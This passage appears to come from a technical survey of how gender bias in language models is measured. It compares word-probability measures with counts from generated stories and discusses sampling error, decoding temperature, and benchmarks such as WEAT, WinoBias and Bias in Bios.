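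Language models are less accurate on less clear-cut questions. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), which used 100 stories, two model judges agreed with the majority view of four people 69% to 86% of the time on questions such as which character had higher status and who was the main character. These figures do not cover gender, which is usually easier to identify, but they are a reason to check a model judge's accuracy separately for each question.

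### Texts that name no gender

Researchers can drop texts that don't specify a gender, count each as half male and half female, or report them separately. This choice can reverse a comparison between models. In this example, two hypothetical models each write 100 texts about a nurse.

| | Women | Men | No gender | Gap if neutral texts are dropped | Gap if they count as balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
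| Model A | 45 | 15 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Dropping the neutral texts leaves Model A with 45 women and 15 men, a split of 75% to 25%. Counting them as balanced adds 20 to each side, which gives 65% to 35%. Model B is less biased under the first rule, but Model A is less biased under the second.

*Neutrality Bites* provides an example of how a bias score depends on the treatment of gender-neutral text, although its stories are about animals, not occupations. Six models wrote 23,800 stories. The main character was masculine in 40.6% and feminine in 2.2%. Another 38.2% used neutral pronouns, mostly "it", and 19% used only the animal's name. Excluding these last two groups makes 95% of the remaining characters masculine, a gap of 0.90 between the masculine and feminine shares. Counting them as balanced reduces the gap to 0.38.

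The study argues that neutral language can hide the near absence of female characters, and the gap of 0.38, which includes neutral stories, partly hides it. Dropping those stories ignores the 57% of cases in which the models did not specify a gender. Publishing the male, female and neutral shares avoids both problems and lets readers calculate whichever gap they need.

"They" can also refer to a non-binary person. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) counted non-binary characters separately in a test of 12 models and found that they held fewer kinds of jobs than men or women. Creative and design work dominated their jobs in most of the models. A test that dropped every text without "he" or "she" could have missed this.

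### Sampling error and absolute gaps

Suppose a model writes $n$ texts about an occupation, each of which names a gender, and the true probability of a male text is $p$. If $\hat p$ is the share of male texts in the sample, the male-minus-female gap is $\hat d = 2\hat p - 1$. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is:

$$SE(\hat d) = 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model writes about men and women equally often, the gap between their shares in a sample of 30 texts has a standard error of about 0.18. Such a model could easily write 17 stories about men and 13 about women, a gap of 0.13.

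In a skew score, these errors tend to cancel, because some occupations come out too male and others too female. A neutrality score averages the absolute gaps, so an error in either direction raises it. For a balanced occupation, the expected absolute gap is approximately:

$$E|\hat d| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; SE(\hat d) \approx 0.80 \times 0.18 \approx 0.15$$

A model that is perfectly balanced on every occupation would therefore score about 0.15 instead of zero. Adding occupations does not reduce this inflation. With 40 occupations, the score would usually fall between 0.11 and 0.18, so even a correctly calculated range of chance variation would exclude the true value of zero. Generating more texts per occupation reduces the inflation slowly, and bringing it down to 0.01 would take about 6,400 texts per occupation.

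The inflation is largest for balanced models and almost disappears for very one-sided ones:

| True split | True absolute gap | Expected with 30 texts | Expected with 64 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 60/40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 90/10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Small samples thus make fairly balanced models harder to tell apart. Unequal sample sizes can also make equally balanced models score differently. Lum and colleagues generated 64 texts per task and occupation for Google's Flan-PaLM models but 30 for the other models, so a balanced Flan-PaLM model would have looked better than an equally balanced Llama model. Dropping neutral texts makes the problem worse by shrinking the sample. If 12 of 30 texts name no gender, only 18 remain, and a balanced model's expected neutrality score rises to about 0.19.

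Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that sampling error inflates the expected value of several measures of how much a system's accuracy varies between groups. The same reasoning applies to gender gaps, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. They instead use the variance between groups and subtract the average sampling variance, which equals the expected excess. On a real income dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after the correction.

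If all 30 texts are about women, the standard error calculated from the observed share is zero, even though a model that writes about women 95% of the time would produce 30 out of 30 about one time in five. Such one-sided results are common. *Generating the Modal Worker* found that, in the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral models gave every invented person the same gender.

Sampling noise does not inflate absolute gaps between probabilities read directly from a model. A neutrality score of 0.15 could therefore reflect a real imbalance if it is computed from those probabilities, but mostly chance if it is computed from 30 texts per occupation.

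### Early tests on GPT-2

Early generation studies often gave the gender in the prompt and had the model fill in the job. Sheng and colleagues used openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man was known for", and also varied race and sexual orientation. They tested the small version of GPT-2 and an older Google model, generating 500 samples for each combination of group and type of opening.

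To measure regard, Sheng and colleagues had three people label each of 360 texts, with words such as "woman" replaced by "XYZ" so that the group mentioned would not influence the labels. Sheng and colleagues then trained a classifier on some of these labels. It was about 79% accurate on a test set of only 30 texts, so its true accuracy could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

GPT-2's texts about jobs showed more negative regard for women than for men, while its texts about how people were known or described showed the reverse. Sheng and colleagues note that "prostitute" appeared often among the jobs, so the result for women may depend heavily on that one word. Sentiment was a weaker substitute for regard in the texts about jobs, where human labels for the two had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.95 in the other texts. Job descriptions often use neutral wording even when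 the job has low status.

Kirk and colleagues counted the jobs named in generated text instead of scoring the text for sentiment or regard. They generated 396,000 short completions from GPT-2, including 7,000 each for "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a". Software extracted the job titles but found none in about a tenth of the sentences that named a group.

Eight jobs made up half of GPT-2's results for women, compared with 16 for men. The five most common jobs accounted for 41% of the women's results, against 17% of employed women in the United States. For men the figures were 24% and 10%, so GPT-2 exaggerated the concentration of both genders in a few jobs. Waitress was the most common job for women, at 14%. Kirk and colleagues counted "waiter" and "waitress" as different jobs, so some of the difference between the men's and women's lists comes from English having two words for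 the same work.

*When LLMs Imagine People* also compared men's and women's jobs. For each model, it added up the absolute differences between the percentage of men and the percentage of women who had each kind of job. The total was 54 for GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano, the most balanced models, and 90 for Mistral-medium, the least balanced. Half the total is the share of women who would have to change jobs to match the men, or 27% for the most balanced models and 45% for Mistral-medium.

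### Descriptions in English and Italian

*Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025) studied how nine models continued prompts that stated both a job and a gender. An English prompt might begin "they are a kitchen helper and they are", with "he" or "she" in other versions. In Italian, the job title usually shows gender, so the word for a lawyer was "avvocato", "avvocata" or the neutral "avvocat*". Two annotators labelled 4,500 of the completions by hand.

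In English, 4% of completions about women mentioned physical appearance, compared with 1% of those about men and none for "they". Personal identity, such as family life, came up in 23% of completions about women and 21% of those about men. With roughly 750 English texts per gender, the difference in mentions of appearance is larger than chance would normally produce, but the difference in mentions of identity is not.

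The annotators also looked for language about agency (ambition, competence, independence) and communion (warmth, care for others). Communal language dominated the English completions about women in almost all the models. Instruction-tuned models tended to use more agentic language for women than base models did, but they usually used more communal language too. In Italian, they used less agentic language for women than base models did. Casula and colleagues suggest this is because developers focus their post-training on English.

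The models also sometimes changed the gender stated in the prompt. This was rare in English, but in Italian it happened in an average of 9% of completions for feminine prompts and 25% for neutral ones, and never for masculine prompts. About 90% of the changes were to the masculine. The 25% figure is partly due to Italian itself, which has no widely accepted neutral form. The neutral asterisk is mostly used informally online.

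Casula and colleagues converted the completions into vectors and grouped similar ones to compare descriptions without human labels. Texts about the same job tended to group together, and the effect was only slightly stronger within a gender (about 0.55 on Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size) than across genders (0.50). Across genders, texts about different jobs were less alike than expected by chance. They conclude that gender largely shapes how the models describe professions, but this looks too strong given the small difference for texts about the same job. Some of the separation by gender may also come from gendered words in the completions, because removing the prompt leaves any later "she" or "woman" in place.

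### More women, in a familiar order

Chen and colleagues did not specify a gender when they collected stories from ten models, including GPT-4o and versions of Gemini, Gemma and Llama. Each model wrote 7,950 stories, 75 for each of 106 occupations, with an average length of nearly 1,400 words.

For most models, women were the main characters in roughly 65% to 80% of stories, and for some the share was higher. In every model, men were less than 20% of main characters in the median occupation, compared with 47% in the US workforce data. Averaged over occupations, men's share of main characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the workforce. These averages use signed differences, so sampling errors in opposite directions tend to cancel rather than inflate them.

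Chen and colleagues compared the rankings of occupations using Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that two rankings agree on about 75% of pairs of occupations. Tau was 0.34 to 0.66 between the models' rankings and the workforce, and 0.46 to 0.74 between the models' rankings and human ratings of how male or female each job seems. For GPT-4o, the two values were close, at 0.54 and 0.57.

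The closer match with human ratings may be partly due to how jobs are categorised. The ratings treat "writer" and "author" as separate jobs, while the labour statistics combine them, so the workforce ranking is less detailed.

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the tilt towards women. Their evidence is that GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released before such training was common, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

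## How the two measures are connected, and what agreement would mean

A model draws its text from the same probabilities that researchers can read directly, so the two kinds of measure are mathematically connected. Their results match for a single next word, apart from chance, but can differ widely for a whole story without either being wrong.

### From one word to a whole story

Suppose a researcher repeatedly gives a model the words "Accountant is" and samples the next word at temperature 1, with no words excluded. As the number of samples grows, the share that are "he" approaches the probability the model gives to "he". This is why Lum and colleagues regard such probabilities as a kind of behaviour.

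Counting words in generated text is much slower than reading their probabilities, which takes one run of the model. In the earlier invented example, male words had a probability of 0.9% after "accountant is" and female words 0.1%. Drawing 10,000 words would produce about 100 gendered ones, and a 90/10 split among those would still have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

A story requires hundreds of draws. As with a single sentence, the probability of one particular text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The probability that a story is about a woman is the sum of these products over every text that makes the character a woman:

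$$P(\text{woman}\mid x)=\sum_{w\in W}\;\prod_{i}P(w_i\mid x,\,w_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $W$ is the set of all texts that a classifier would label as being about a woman, and $w_i$ is token $i$ of text $w$. Nobody can compute this sum in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. If we generate 30 stories, the share that are about a woman is an estimate of the sum.

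The sum becomes easier to understand if each text stops at its first gendered pronoun. Let $h$ be everything the model writes before that pronoun:

$$P(\text{first pronoun is female}\mid x)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid x)\,P(\text{female pronoun}\mid x,h)$$

A next-word test on the same prompt computes only the term of this sum in which $h$ is empty and the pronoun comes immediately. If the test uses a different prompt, the number it computes does not appear in the sum.

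The table shows how an invented model might write stories about a teacher.

| How the story begins | Share of stories | "She" as first pronoun | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a woman's name | 50% | 99% | 49.5% |
| With a man's name | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| With "the teacher" and no name | 30% | 50% | 15.0% |
| All stories | 100% | | 64.7% |

A researcher who tested only the pronoun after "the teacher" would find male and female pronouns equally likely, but 65% of the stories are about women. In most of them, a name indicates the character's gender before any pronoun appears. A noun such as "mother" or "waitress" has the same effect. Prompts that ask for the character's full name, as Chen and colleagues' did, probably make it more common for a name to come before any pronoun.

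*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection directly in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Before filling any blank, these models estimate the probability of every word at every position. Each estimate in effect sums over all the ways the other blanks could be filled, which an ordinary model cannot do in one step.

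Che and colleagues found the position near the start of a story that was most likely to hold a gendered pronoun and measured the probability of female pronouns there. They then generated 120 stories for each of 60 occupations at temperature 1, filling one blank at a time. Across occupations, the rank correlation between the probabilities and the share of stories about women was 0.97 for the model LLaDA and 0.95 for the model Dream. The remaining differences were close to what chance would produce, apart from a small lean towards women. The two kinds of measure give nearly the same result when the prompt is the same, the probability is measured at the right position and the sampling is exact.

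### Different prompts and different exclusions

Most comparisons change the prompt between the two measures. Lum and colleagues measured word probabilities after "Nurse is" but generated text by asking for a bedtime story. Even a much smaller change in the prompt can affect the results.

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between a male and a female pronoun for the blank in "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." In some runs, they first added a sentence about the customer's car. It used "her" or "his" to refer to the customer, so it gave no information about the mechanic.

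Without the extra sentence, four of the five models chose female pronouns more often for roles that people rate as more feminine. With it, the correlation weakened and in most cases was no longer significant. In most models, the customer's pronoun predicted the model's choice better than any other factor the researchers examined, including the stereotype. Unrelated sentences without pronouns usually had a smaller effect.

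This may be close to the most that a single added sentence can change the results, because the models had to choose between "he" and "she" and a pronoun in the sentence just before is a strong cue. But the result shows that changing the prompt can affect how a model orders occupations, as well as its overall tilt toward "he" or "she".

The two measures also tend to exclude different texts. Rescaling the probabilities of male and female words excludes every text in which some other word comes next, whereas story counts usually exclude only the texts that never reveal a gender. Suppose that after "The nurse", the first gendered word comes immediately in 2% of a model's texts, later in 68%, and never in 30%. If 75% of the immediate words and 55% of the later ones are female, the rescaled probability is 75%, but the nurse is female in about 56% of the texts that reveal a gender.

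Researchers can also create disagreement by comparing a model's most likely answer with a single random sample of its output. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) studied misgendering, which here means using the wrong pronoun for someone whose pronouns the prompt has given. They adapted each of three data sets for both kinds of test. In the probability test, they took the pronoun that made the whole sentence most likely. In the generation test, they took the first pronoun in a continuation written by the model. Across six models, the two tests gave conflicting results on 20.2% of instances.

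Some conflict is unavoidable with this design. Under simplifying assumptions, Subramonian and colleagues derive the lowest possible rate of conflict as one minus the share of the most likely pronoun. If a model gives "she" a probability of 60% and "he" 40%, a single draw will conflict with the most likely answer 40% of the time, even though the draws follow the probabilities exactly. Comparing the probability of "she" with its share over many draws avoids this problem.

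Their probability test also uses the words after the blank. In "[MASK] rarely showed any emotion", the phrase about emotion can affect which pronoun makes the sentence most likely. A model writing from left to right generates the pronoun before that phrase.

On the data set that supplied this sentence, the results of the two tests were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between -0.05 and 0.18. On another, where Subramonian and colleagues built the test sentences from the models' own continuations, the coefficients were between 0.40 and 0.76. This suggests that probabilities predict generated text better when the test sentence resembles what the model would write. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the test sentences in the second data set already contained the models' own words, and results on the first were often so one-sided that there was little variation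 to correlate.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

Decoding settings control how the software chooses words from the probabilities. The softmax formula shows what temperature does to the ratio between two tokens:

$$\frac{P_T(\text{she})}{P_T(\text{he})}=\left(\frac{P_1(\text{she})}{P_1(\text{he})}\right)^{1/T}$$

At temperature 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a ratio of 1.5 to 1 becomes 2.25 to 1. The table shows what happens to a 60/40 split.

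| Setting | Ratio | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60/40 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.8 to 1 | 64/36 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69/31 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88/12 |
| Always the likeliest word (greedy decoding) | | 100/0 |

A researcher who reads the probabilities at temperature 1 and generates text at 0.2 will therefore find much stronger bias in the text. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a temperature of 0.7 partly because greedy decoding could hide variation in a model's preferences. Top-p sampling can remove the less likely pronoun altogether. For example, if "she" has a probability of 92% and top-p is 0.9, "he" never appears.

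Differences in temperature can also reverse a comparison between models. A model that gives "she" a probability of 65% will write "she" about 78% of the time at temperature 0.5. A second model that gives "she" 70% will write it only 70% of the time at temperature 1, although its probabilities are more one-sided. Leaving each model at its default temperature, as Lum and colleagues did, therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of its temperature.

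Lowering the temperature does not affect all bias scores in the same way. Suppose a model gives women 60% for one job and men 60% for another. At temperature 0.5, the neutrality score nearly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.38, but the skew stays at zero. Che and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, and found that greedy decoding raised its overall share of stories about women only slightly, from 78.6% to 81.7%. The difference between the two scores may help explain this. Greedy decoding makes each prompt completely one-sided because it produces the same story every time, but if roughly four in five prompts already lean female, the average hardly changes.

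Temperature cannot change which of two words is more likely, but it can change which gender is more likely when one gender's probability is spread over more words. Suppose a model begins a story with one of four women's names, each with a probability of 15%, or with one man's name, with a probability of 40%. At temperature 1, 60% of the stories are about women. At temperature 0.5, 36% are, and under greedy decoding none are. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) cites an earlier finding that temperature can reverse the direction of a measured bias, and this is one way that could happen.

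The effect of temperature varies by model, as it did among the versions of OLMo that Thaler and colleagues compared. *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests whether models associate places with men or women, found that temperature made little difference for most of the models tested. The exception was a DeepSeek chat model, which tended towards neutral answers at higher temperatures but could turn almost equal probabilities for a man and a woman into a clear preference at temperatures near zero.

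Researchers also have to choose the length of the generated text. In tests of GPT-2 with prompts about religion, *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found that a bias ratio did not rise or fall steadily with length and was lowest at 40 tokens.

Diffusion models can generate words at rates that differ from their probabilities, even at temperature 1. LLaDA's default method draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities, and blanks the rest again. A less likely pronoun is therefore more likely to be blanked, which gives the likelier pronoun another chance to be drawn. Che and colleagues estimate that this effect alone would make an option with a 40% probability appear 22% of the time.

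The order in which a model fills in words also matters. LLaDA gave a 66% probability that a manager was female, but only 21% of its stories about managers featured a woman when it used the default method with a temperature of 0.5 and top-p of 0.9. Those sampling settings favour the likelier pronoun, which would have raised the share above 66%, so they cannot explain the reversal. Che and colleagues found that filling in the positions where the model was most confident first tended to create a context that favoured men before the first pronoun appeared.

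### Adding up paths through the text

*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) introduced TreeTracer, a tool that combines generated text with word probabilities. A user enters a prompt with a gap, such as "[Placeholder] decided to work as", and two lists of words to fill it, such as men's and women's names. The tool generates hundreds of continuations and records the probability of each word. It then groups continuations with similar grammar and merges shared words into a branching diagram.

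TreeTracer can also calculate probabilities for words that a model never wrote. If "nurse" appears in the generated texts after women's names but not after men's, its count for men's names is zero, but TreeTracer can still put those names into the same prompt and read the probability of "nurse" at that point.

TreeTracer compares the lists by averaging a word's probability over each one and dividing one average by the sum of the two. In an example from Pelossi and colleagues, "she" has a probability of 0.80 after text about a nurse and 0.60 after text about a receptionist, for an average of 0.70. Its probability is 0.15 for a doctor and 0.05 for a mechanic, for an average of 0.10. The first list's share is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10), or 87.5%.

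They also tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss model, with a prompt about what someone wants to become after getting a degree. Women's names accounted for 60.2% of the combined probability of "teacher", 48.7% for "lawyer" and 40.7% for "doctor". These figures come from one prompt and 15 names of each gender, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of the model's bias. The test also goes from gender to job, whereas most tests of generated stories go from job to gender.

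TreeTracer's scores are not shares of texts. One score averages the probability of a word at one branch, without multiplying by the probability of reaching that branch. Another adds up a word's probabilities over all the texts on a path but divides by the smaller number of texts kept for the diagram. In Pelossi and colleagues' example, 50 texts share a path and the diagram keeps five. If the next word had a probability of 0.5 in each of the 50 texts, the score would be 5, which is too high to be a probability.

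To estimate the share of stories about women, a researcher would instead multiply the probabilities along each path up to the first word that reveals the gender, and add up the products for the paths that lead to a woman. Suppose the paths explored so far total 0.62 for women and 0.21 for men. The other 0.17 belongs to unexplored paths, so the probability of a story about a woman lies between 0.62 and 0.79. This range has no sampling error, but it could be very wide if the model can begin a story in many ways.

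### Asking a model about its probabilities

When a provider withholds probabilities, a researcher might instead ask the model whether "he" or "she" is more likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested whether such questions give the same results as reading the probabilities directly. The study used three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

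In the simplest experiment, Hu and Levy read the probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large". They then asked the model which word was most likely to come next after the same fragment, and read the probability of "wings" as the answer. Other experiments asked whether "arrow" or "interview" was the more plausible ending to "The archer released the", or which of two sentences was better English. Because they read probabilities in every case, sampling cannot explain the differences.

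In Hu and Levy's tests, word probabilities read directly from a model nearly always identified the plausible word or grammatical sentence at least as well as the model's answers to questions did. The two methods generally correlated less as the wording and the task moved further from ordinary next-word prediction. Answering a question about a sentence requires a model to report on its own predictions, which Hu and Levy call metalinguistic judgment. The tests covered grammar and plausibility in models that are now old, so they do not show how much a current assistant's answers about gender would differ from its word probabilities.

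Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a large gap between what a model describes and what it produces. They told GPT-4o to choose one option 70% of the time and another 30%, and it chose the first in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

Describing a distribution stated in the prompt requires little more than repeating the instruction, so the comparison with real opinion surveys is stronger evidence. In that comparison, GPT-4o answered 100 survey questions as 100 different personas. The distance between its pooled answers and those of real respondents was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When the model instead described the expected distribution of answers, the distance was 0.22.

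The collapse to one answer already appeared in the model's probabilities. For some tasks, the most likely answer had such a high probability that restoring a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, while the provider's maximum was 2. The problem would have been visible in the probabilities, but not in the model's own description of the distribution. Similarly, an assistant could state that half of the nurses it wrote about would be men and half women, and still write almost entirely about women.

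### Ordering, skew and the ranking of models

Two measures can agree on the ordering of occupations, the overall skew, or which model is less biased. The table gives the female share for three occupations in two invented models. Skew is the male share minus the female share, and a lower neutrality score means less bias.

| | Model A: probability | Model A: generated | Model B: probability | Model B: generated |
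|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Carpenter | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Skew | 0.07 | -0.57 | 0.07 | -0.20 |
| Neutrality | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Both measures rank nurse first, teacher second and carpenter last in both models, so the rank correlation across occupations is 1. But the probabilities lean slightly towards men, while the generated texts lean towards women. By neutrality score, model A is less biased on the probabilities, but model B is less biased on the generated texts.

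This happens because the generated texts include more women overall. In Model A, that moves nurse and teacher much further from parity. In Model B, the share for nurse stays the same, and carpenter moves closer to parity. A rank correlation does not change with such shifts as long as the occupations stay in the same order.

The two measures can also agree on average but disagree about particular jobs. If Model A's generated shares were 0.20 for nurse, 0.50 for teacher and 0.70 for carpenter, its skew and neutrality scores would exactly match those from its probabilities, even though the values for nurse and carpenter would be swapped.

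Which kind of agreement matters depends on the decision. A researcher looking for the most stereotyped occupations needs the ordering of occupations. A publisher who wants to know how often girls will appear in a set of stories needs the skew, and a company choosing between two models needs their ranking. A high correlation across occupations within one model would help the researcher but would not help the company choose a model.

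### Noisy scores and small numbers of models

Even if two measures reflect the same underlying bias, noise will reduce the correlation between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman derived the attenuation formula for this in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

$R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Reliability is the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than noise. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.51. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. It applies to ordinary correlations and is an approximation for rank correlations.

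One source of noise is the limited number of generated texts. Suppose a model's true female shares are fairly near 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between occupations. With 30 texts per occupation, the standard error of each share is about 9 points, so the reliability is about 0.55. Even a measure that captured the true shares perfectly would have an expected correlation of only 0.74 with the observed shares. With 300 texts per occupation, the expected correlation would be about 0.96.

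Scores based on word probabilities can also be unreliable if they change with the wording. When Lum and colleagues varied the wording, results changed more on the short benchmark than on the longer writing tasks. Averaging over many templates makes a score more reliable if the aim is to measure the model's general tendency rather than its response to one sentence.

Another problem with comparing across models is that there are usually few of them. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. If the top model on one measure came fourth on the other and the remaining six stayed in the same order, the correlation would be 0.79, which is barely significant.

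A study of seven models can easily miss a real relationship. In the example where noise reduces a true correlation from 0.8 to 0.51, such a study would find a significant result only about one time in six. With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with true values from about -0.4 to 0.9. Reaching significance would take about 17 models for a correlation of 0.5 and about 44 for one of 0.3.

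Lum and colleagues had both measures for seven models, three versions of Llama-2 and four of Flan-PaLM. Models from the same family share much of their design and training, so these seven provide less information than seven unrelated models would. The lack of a significant correlation in this sample means the short test has not been shown to be a reliable guide, but it does not establish that the two measures are unrelated.

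Comparisons across occupations use more data points than comparisons across models. With 40 occupations, a rank correlation of only about 0.31 is statistically significant, so researchers can show that the two measures rank occupations similarly much more easily than they can show that the measures agree on which model is less biased.

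## Correlation studies on embeddings and fine-tuned models

The claim that intrinsic and extrinsic bias measures disagree comes from correlation studies published between 2020 and 2022. Researchers tested static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, and models such as BERT and GPT-2, often after fine-tuning them for a single task. These systems are much older than current assistants, which handle most tasks without a separately trained classifier. Most of the studies compared representation measures with task measures, so they are only indirect evidence on whether bias in word probabilities predicts bias in generated text.

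### WEAT, a bias score for word vectors

Many of these studies used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) or a version of it. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used WEAT to look for associations that psychologists had found with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair words from different categories.

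WEAT compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions. For a word $w$, a set of male words $A$ and a set of female words $B$, the association is:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

A positive value means the word lies closer to the male words. The test then compares two equally large sets of target words, for example male-majority jobs $X$ and female-majority jobs $Y$. The effect size is the difference between their average associations, divided by the standard deviation over all the target words:

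$$d=\frac{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\mathrm{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose carpenter has an association of 0.10, lawyer 0.06, librarian -0.04 and nurse -0.12. The male jobs average 0.08 and the female jobs -0.08, a difference of 0.16. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.086, so the effect size is 1.86, close to the maximum of 2.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect size a measure of how cleanly the two groups of jobs separate. If a change to the embedding shrank all four values to a tenth, the effect size would still be 1.86, even though every job would be almost equally close to the male and female words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution for another reason, citing a 2019 proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

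WEAT originally came with ten sets of word lists, three of which became standard for measuring gender bias. Test 6 compares career with family, test 7 compares maths with the arts, and test 8 compares science with the arts. The lists include words such as "salary", "algebra" and "poetry", but hardly any job titles.

### WinoBias and Bias in Bios

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Working out whom the pronoun refers to in Type 1 sentences, such as the earlier one about a physician hiring a secretary, requires world knowledge. In Type 2 sentences, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", the grammar is enough. Every sentence has a male and a female version, and the bias score is the difference in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical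 sentences.

The three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested scored an average of 21.1 F1 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. One of them, a neural network that was then the best published system, scored 76.0 on stereotypical Type 1 sentences and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. On Type 2 sentences, it scored 88.7 and 75.2, respectively.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the network's word embeddings with debiased ones. With people's names hidden in both cases, this reduced the gap from 21.3 to 7.9 points on Type 1 sentences and from 16.1 to 0.9 on Type 2. Changing the embeddings can therefore change how biased an application is, but this comparison doesn't test whether a score such as WEAT can predict the size of that change.

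The large gaps arise partly because the test sentences contain few clues to the right answer. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary documents, the network's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that WinoBias covers only two genders and a fixed set of 40 jobs. Some of those jobs are hardly stereotyped. WinoBias counts salesperson as male, although 48% of salespeople were women, and editor as female, although only 52% of editors were.

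Bias in Bios, a 2019 collection of biographies, tests occupation prediction, in which a classifier takes a biography and chooses the person's job from a list. The usual bias score compares the true positive rates for men and women, meaning the share of each group in a given job whom the classifier labels correctly. If it correctly labels 80% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 10 percentage points. Researchers either add up the absolute gaps over all jobs or calculate how strongly the gaps correlate with the share of women in each job.

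The correlation can depend on how many men and women are in the test data. Orgad and Belinkov tested one classifier on the original biographies and on a subset with equal numbers of men and women in every job. For true positive rates, the correlation between the gender gap and the share of women hardly changed (0.78 and 0.75). For precision, the share of the classifier's answers that are right, the correlation went from 0.71 to -0.89.

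This reversal probably comes from the unequal numbers of men and women. Over 90% of nurses in the collection are women, so "nurse" is often the right answer for a woman. Removing most of the female nurses leaves fewer correct answers, while the classifier still wrongly labels some other women as nurses. A study that correlated a representation measure with the precision gap could therefore find a positive or a negative relationship depending on the test set.

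### Changing the bias of embeddings on purpose

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked whether an embedding with a lower WEAT score makes an application less biased. Much research on debiasing had assumed that it does, but they knew of no study that had confirmed this.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained English and Spanish embeddings with word2vec and fastText. Word2vec learns a separate vector for each word, while fastText builds a word's vector partly from shorter strings of letters in the word, so words with similar spellings affect each other's vectors. To get embeddings with many different levels of bias, they both reduced the bias (debiasing) and increased it (overbiasing).

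They changed the bias of the embeddings in two ways. The first was to remove sentences from the training text, always less than 5% of it. Removing sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" reduced the bias, and removing anti-stereotypical sentences increased it. The second was to adjust the word vectors after training, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse, for up to five rounds. After each change they calculated WEAT, trained an application on the new embedding and measured the application's bias. They trained hundreds of models in total.

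The two applications were the coreference network, tested on WinoBias, and a system that detected hate speech in tweets. The hate speech system's bias score was the difference in precision or recall between tweets aimed at different groups, where recall is the share of hateful tweets that the system catches. The English test compared tweets aimed at men and women, and the Spanish tests covered hate speech against women and against migrants.

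| Task | Correlation with WEAT using word2vec | Correlation with WEAT using fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate and positive | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Negative for precision |
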